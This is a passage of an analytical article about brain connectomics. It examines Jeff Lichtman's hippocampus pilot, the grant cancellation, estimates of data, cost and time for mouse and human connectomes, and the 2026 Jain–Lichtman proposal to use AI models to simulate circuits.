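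Pyr describes this dataset as part of BRAIN CONNECTS, but the researchers began work on it in 2021, two years before the award, and other grants paid for the imaging equipment. The dataset covers 1% of the volume that Lichtman's team promised. It shows that the partners can map and proofread a piece of hippocampus, but it does not test whether the new microscopes and milling can handle a hundred times as much.

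No map of the full 10 cubic millimetres appears to have been published. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still mentioned "mapping a portion of the mouse brain" among the projects that would benefit from methods developed for the fruit fly, so Google at least has not given up on it. The original schedule put the heaviest imaging before about March 2026. The cancellation can explain only part of the delay, because the universities were still building microscopes when it came, more than a year and a half after the award.

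### One large project or many small ones

Gomez-Marin complains that large projects use up money and talent. A more specific complaint is that they crowd out early-career scientists. A researcher starting a laboratory needs small grants for her own ideas, and an agency that has committed millions to a consortium for five years can't spend that money on her. This complaint is stronger when the total budget is shrinking, as it was in 2025.

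Supporters of the project reply, as Lichtman had, that no single laboratory could do this work. Splitting the $30 million among dozens of laboratories would pay for many good experiments, but none would produce a map of the hippocampal formation. Small laboratories would also benefit from the project. James Eberwine, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had no part in the grants, told The Transmitter that both the data and the techniques would be open to everyone.

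This settles whether such a map needs a consortium, but not whether the map is worth more than the experiments the same money could have funded, which is hard to judge until the map is finished. The cancellation also exposed a weakness of large projects that neither side had stressed. Because the money went through one university, laboratories at Princeton and MIT lost their funding in a dispute between Harvard and the government.

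Davi Bock, who co-wrote *The Mind of a Mouse*, ran the laboratory that took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of a fly's brain. He now leads a $19 million effort at the University of Vermont to share that kind of microscopy, described in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). He wants to image smaller samples for researchers who have no access to the equipment, often so that they can compare them, rather than look for another "Mount Everest" to map. Samuel's grant at Harvard was also meant to help laboratories without the equipment, but the government cancelled it along with Lichtman's.

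## Lichtman's estimates for a whole mouse brain and a human brain, 2020 to 2026

The hippocampus pilot is unfinished, so Lichtman still bases his forecasts for a whole mouse brain on H01 and on the speed he expects from newer machines.

Lichtman still estimates the data at an exabyte, the figure he gave with Abbott and colleagues in 2020. The NIH award added a schedule. In an undated interview with Salt after the award, *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, he said that once the pilot had proved its techniques could scale, the rest would be "just a matter of buying more machines" with "a lot of money" from the government. In late 2024 he told Carroll that work on a whole mouse brain could probably start in about five years and that the imaging could maybe be finished within about five more, around 2034. Tracing and proofreading would take additional time.

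He gave neither interviewer a total cost. The closest he has come is the estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in the 2020 commentary, which he wrote with 24 co-authors. He told Carroll that a multibeam microscope costs about $5 million and guessed that there were 10 or 15 in the world.

### How much data

An exabyte is consistent with the data volumes that smaller projects have produced or planned. H01 came to 1,400 terabytes for about one cubic millimetre, which scales to 0.7 exabytes for a mouse brain 500 times that size. The Gazette's forecast for the pilot scales to 0.5 exabytes, and Januszewski's to between 0.8 and 1.25, depending on how much tissue his figure covers.

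Much of this spread probably comes from the size of the voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. Halving their width in each dimension multiplies the data by eight. The exabyte estimate corresponds to voxels about 8 nanometres across, and 10-nanometre voxels would produce about half as much data. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) estimated only 85.7 petabytes because they assumed 18-nanometre voxels, about the largest they thought would still allow the finest fibres to be traced.

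Two published figures fall outside this range. The magazine Nautilus gave two exabytes in an early 2020 article about Lichtman, but that number came from the journalist, not Lichtman. Marini gave 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes for a mouse brain. That figure is far too low and almost certainly refers to the hippocampus pilot.

Storing an exabyte is expensive but possible. The hard disks would cost $11 million at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts the cost of cloud storage at more than $1 billion. However, the project would not have to keep every raw image. Collins and colleagues describe software that shrank electron microscope images up to 128-fold with little harm to the tracing. At that ratio, an exabyte would shrink to about 8 petabytes.

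### Imaging a brain in five years

At 50 terabytes a day, the highest rate the pilot team expected, recording an exabyte would take about 55 years. Finishing in five years would require about 550 terabytes a day, 11 times as much. The pilot team planned to use two microscopes to produce its 50 terabytes, so imaging a whole brain in five years would take about 22. That is more of these microscopes than Lichtman thought existed in 2024, and at his price they would cost $110 million.

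It is less certain that each microscope could keep up 25 terabytes a day. Imaging H01 took 326 days, according to Collins and colleagues, which works out to about 4.3 terabytes a day. The newer microscopes have 91 beams instead of 61, which should make them about 1.5 times as fast, but the plan required them to be nearly six times as fast. Collins and colleagues calculate that, at H01's pace, one multibeam microscope would need 438 years to image a mouse brain, and $100 million worth of them would need 17.5 years. Pauses for ion-beam milling could slow the work further.

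Multibeam microscopes may also be poor value. A group at Princeton modified older transmission electron microscopes, which send electrons through a slice instead of scanning its surface, for about $500,000 each. The group projected that each would work three times as fast as H01's microscope, at an eighth of the price. At that speed, 200 of them, costing $100 million, could image a mouse brain in about eight months. The calculation assumes that almost no slices are lost or damaged, which is hard to achieve with slices 45 nanometres thick.

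Lichtman told Salt that a whole brain would take about 80,000 slices, compared with 5,000 for H01. For a brain 10 millimetres thick, that means slices of about 125 nanometres, so he was presumably counting on milling. He warned that even a one-in-10,000 accident could be devastating. Over 80,000 slices, such an accident would happen about eight times.

Zimmer (2025) wrote in *The New York Times* that charting a mouse brain would take "decades or centuries" with current methods. This is compatible with Lichtman's five-year estimate, because he assumes many more and faster microscopes. Davi Bock told Zimmer that the project was "totally doable". Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute said his group had recently learned to cut very thin slices from an entire mouse brain, which would remove one of the obstacles that Abbott and colleagues listed.

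### What a mouse brain would cost

The most detailed outside estimate comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, published by Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and identifies this as the most expensive step.

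In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives the cost estimates from Wellcome's 2023 report. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years. Lichtman's schedule implies a similar number of microscopes, 22. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which is plausible for skilled staff. Payne, summarising the same report, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells by computer. Payne's figures need some caution because he gives the proofreading total as $7 billion to $21 billion but also lists proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14 billion to $30 billion.

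The proofreading estimate has changed most since then. If PATHFINDER makes the work 84 times faster, as its developers calculated, 100,000 person-years become about 1,200. The later estimate of savings from synthetic training data implies about 3,400. At Wellcome's cost per person-year, proofreading would then cost between $80 million and $700 million, and the whole map between $1 billion and $2 billion. Computing would be the largest expense, but Payne expects more efficient tracing software to make it 10 to 100 times cheaper, which could reduce the total to the hundreds of millions that Abbott and colleagues predicted. All of this depends on PATHFINDER working as well across a whole brain as it did on one small block of cortex.

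Some forecasts are much more optimistic than Lichtman's. In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years using PRISM, E11 Bio's method of labelling neurons with protein tags. He planned to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year. Five such increases from the hundredth of a cubic millimetre in E11 Bio's first test would be enough for a whole brain, but E11 Bio would have to achieve every one. Schons sees a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the "low hundreds of millions".

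Lichtman assumed that the government would pay. According to Zimmer, Congress cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative by 40% in 2024, and a law signed in March 2025 cut it by another 20%, leaving less than half of the earlier budget.

### A human brain

Lichtman estimates the data for a human brain at about a zettabyte, a thousand times as much as for a mouse brain. A human brain has over 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so two zettabytes may be closer. Collins and colleagues calculate that even with voxels of 18 nanometres, the images would fill 206 exabytes and the hard disks would cost $2.3 billion.

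Viren Jain told Marini that mapping a human brain now "might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years". That is about right for imaging alone, since a billion dollars' worth of the Princeton microscopes would need about 170 years. Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for a first human map. In the preprint of their comparison, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) thought electron microscopes were unlikely to map a human brain "for a very long time". They considered it possible in 25 to 50 years with light microscopes and chemically swollen tissue, but called this highly uncertain. Lichtman told Salt that he did not expect a whole human brain to be mapped in his lifetime.

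Obtaining the tissue is a separate problem, because the fine structure decays so soon after death that someone would have to preserve a healthy brain at the moment of death or earlier. Lichtman told Carroll that he did not know how to do that "without breaking the law, or breaking someone's heart". Surgery supplied fresh tissue for H01 but could not supply a whole healthy brain. Lichtman acknowledged that some scientists believe they can still get useful data from brains preserved soon after death. Researchers could preserve mouse brains at different times after death to test how long a delay still allows tracing.

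A human map would also raise privacy questions, since the wiring may hold the person's memories. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe human connectomes as among the most personal data imaginable and ask whether the individual, the research institution or the funder should own them.

Lichtman is not sure that a whole human brain would be worth mapping at this resolution. He suggested to Salt that, after mapping a whole mouse brain and enough pieces of human brain, researchers might stop finding surprises and could follow the pathways between distant regions with coarser methods. But the argument for mapping a whole mouse brain was that coarser methods cannot show which cells a long axon connects to. The two positions are compatible only if the rules that govern long-range connections in mice also hold in people, and nobody will know that until there is a mouse map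 to compare with human samples.

### Description and understanding

Lichtman does not expect a connectome to explain the brain. In an interview for Nautilus, Grigori Guitchounts, a neuroscience doctoral student, asked him whether people would ever understand the brain holistically, and he said no. He compared the brain to New York City, where too much happens at once for anyone to hold it all in mind, however good the data. He thought scientists should aim to describe the brain, as astronomers use the Hubble telescope to describe the sky, and base their hypotheses on that description.

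His example from H01 is the rare axon that makes dozens of synapses on one cell. Most connections consist of a single synapse, so a cell needs several axons to fire together before it fires. If each cell needed ten, a signal crossing ten synapses in a row would require 10 billion axons to fire in step. Lichtman considers this implausible, though his calculation assumes that cells do not share inputs. He suggested to Salt that strong connections provide fast routes, along which one axon is enough to make the next cell fire, and that these routes may hold what the brain has already learned. The idea came from H01, but the map cannot be used to test it because dead tissue does not show which connections learning strengthened.

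He made a more ambitious argument to Carroll. He said that understanding something means having a shorter account of it that makes the details unnecessary, and that there may be no shorter account of a brain than the brain itself. "If there were, the brains would've been simpler," he said. This assumes that evolution removes whatever a brain can do without. But in the same interview, Lichtman said that the roundworm has far more wiring than a human designer would give it, and that nobody knows what most of it is for. If some of that wiring is unnecessary, a shorter account may exist.

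### The worm objection

Critics of connectomics often note that scientists still cannot fully explain the roundworm's behaviour, decades after mapping its wiring. Lichtman accepts much of this criticism. He told Carroll that a wiring diagram shows "where the information could flow", but not how it does. It leaves out the strength of each synapse, the timing of the signals and the properties of the ion channels, which are the pores in a cell's membrane that determine how the cell responds. He called simulating even a worm "a challenge".

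Schons attributes the difficulty to a lack of recordings, which modellers need to fill in what the wiring doesn't show. A worm moves so quickly that researchers have recorded at most about half of its neurons, and less than a third when it moves freely.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the fly's wiring and from whether each connection excites or inhibits the next cell. When the group simulated the taste of sugar, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly or learn, but it predicted a simple response without measurements of each synapse's strength.

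A second difficulty is that one animal's map may not apply to another. Lichtman and his collaborators mapped several genetically identical worms and found that about 40% of the connections between cells differed from animal to animal. (He recalled 12 worms when he spoke to Carroll, but the 2026 essay gives eight.) Most of the differences were in weak connections, where one cell makes a single synapse on another. Connections with many synapses appeared in every worm.

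If mammals follow the same pattern, a map of one mouse would predict the strong connections in other mice well but the weak ones poorly. Nearly all the connections in H01 were weak. The strong ones could vary too, if Lichtman is right that they hold what an individual has learned. Only maps of several mice could settle this. Wellcome recommends supplementing the whole-brain map with many smaller ones, from tissue in which researchers have also recorded activity or labelled molecules. That would address both difficulties, at additional cost.

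### Simulation and the 2026 essay

In their essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Jain and Lichtman agree that structure alone is not enough, and propose that AI could supply much of what is missing. Researchers would record the activity of some neurons in a piece of brain and then map the wiring of the same piece. Given this wiring, a model would search for the synaptic strengths and cell properties that best reproduce the recordings.

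Lichtman's laboratory is already collecting data of this kind. Its partners at Janelia recorded activity across the brain of a larval zebrafish during about ten behaviours, and the laboratory then imaged the same fish with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the recording covered 70,000 neurons, and such datasets have cost more than $10 million since 2019. Nobody can yet record a whole mouse brain this way, so a mouse model would have to infer much more, using much less data.

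In the essay, Jain and Lichtman also propose three tests of whether scientists understand a circuit. A model should simulate the circuit's activity, predict the effects of silencing cells or cutting connections, and generate artificial connectomes that look like real ones. The second test is the most demanding. Many combinations of synaptic strengths could reproduce the same recordings, but a model with the wrong combination is likely to make incorrect predictions when the circuit changes. The third test is weaker because a program can imitate the look of brain wiring without capturing what it does.

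Lichtman's hopes have changed. In 2024 he told Carroll that complete description might be the best anyone could do, and that it was very different from predicting behaviour. By 2026 he and Jain were treating prediction as a realistic goal. Jain may have been responsible for much of this change, since he had published an article in *Nature* in 2023 on how AI could lead to a better understanding of the brain. But Lichtman had hinted at something similar in 2020, when he told Nautilus that people make money on the stock market by using data well, whether or not they understand economics.

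He has not changed his mind about how well people can understand the brain. The essay describes brains as hard to reduce to a simple model that a person can follow, and turns to AI for that reason. Lichtman also told Salt that he doubted a digital copy of a brain would be conscious, partly because it would need working copies of the eyes, ears and other sense organs to drive its activity.

In 2020 Lichtman was uneasy about where simulation might lead. Guitchounts wrote that Lichtman acknowledged a network wired like a human brain would be "scary" (Guitchounts's word). Lichtman himself said that people would understand such a network no better than they understand deep learning, and would suddenly have "machines that don't need us anymore". Under the 2026 definition, scientists could claim to understand a brain once they had a simulation that predicted its behaviour, even if none of them could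 explain how the simulation worked.
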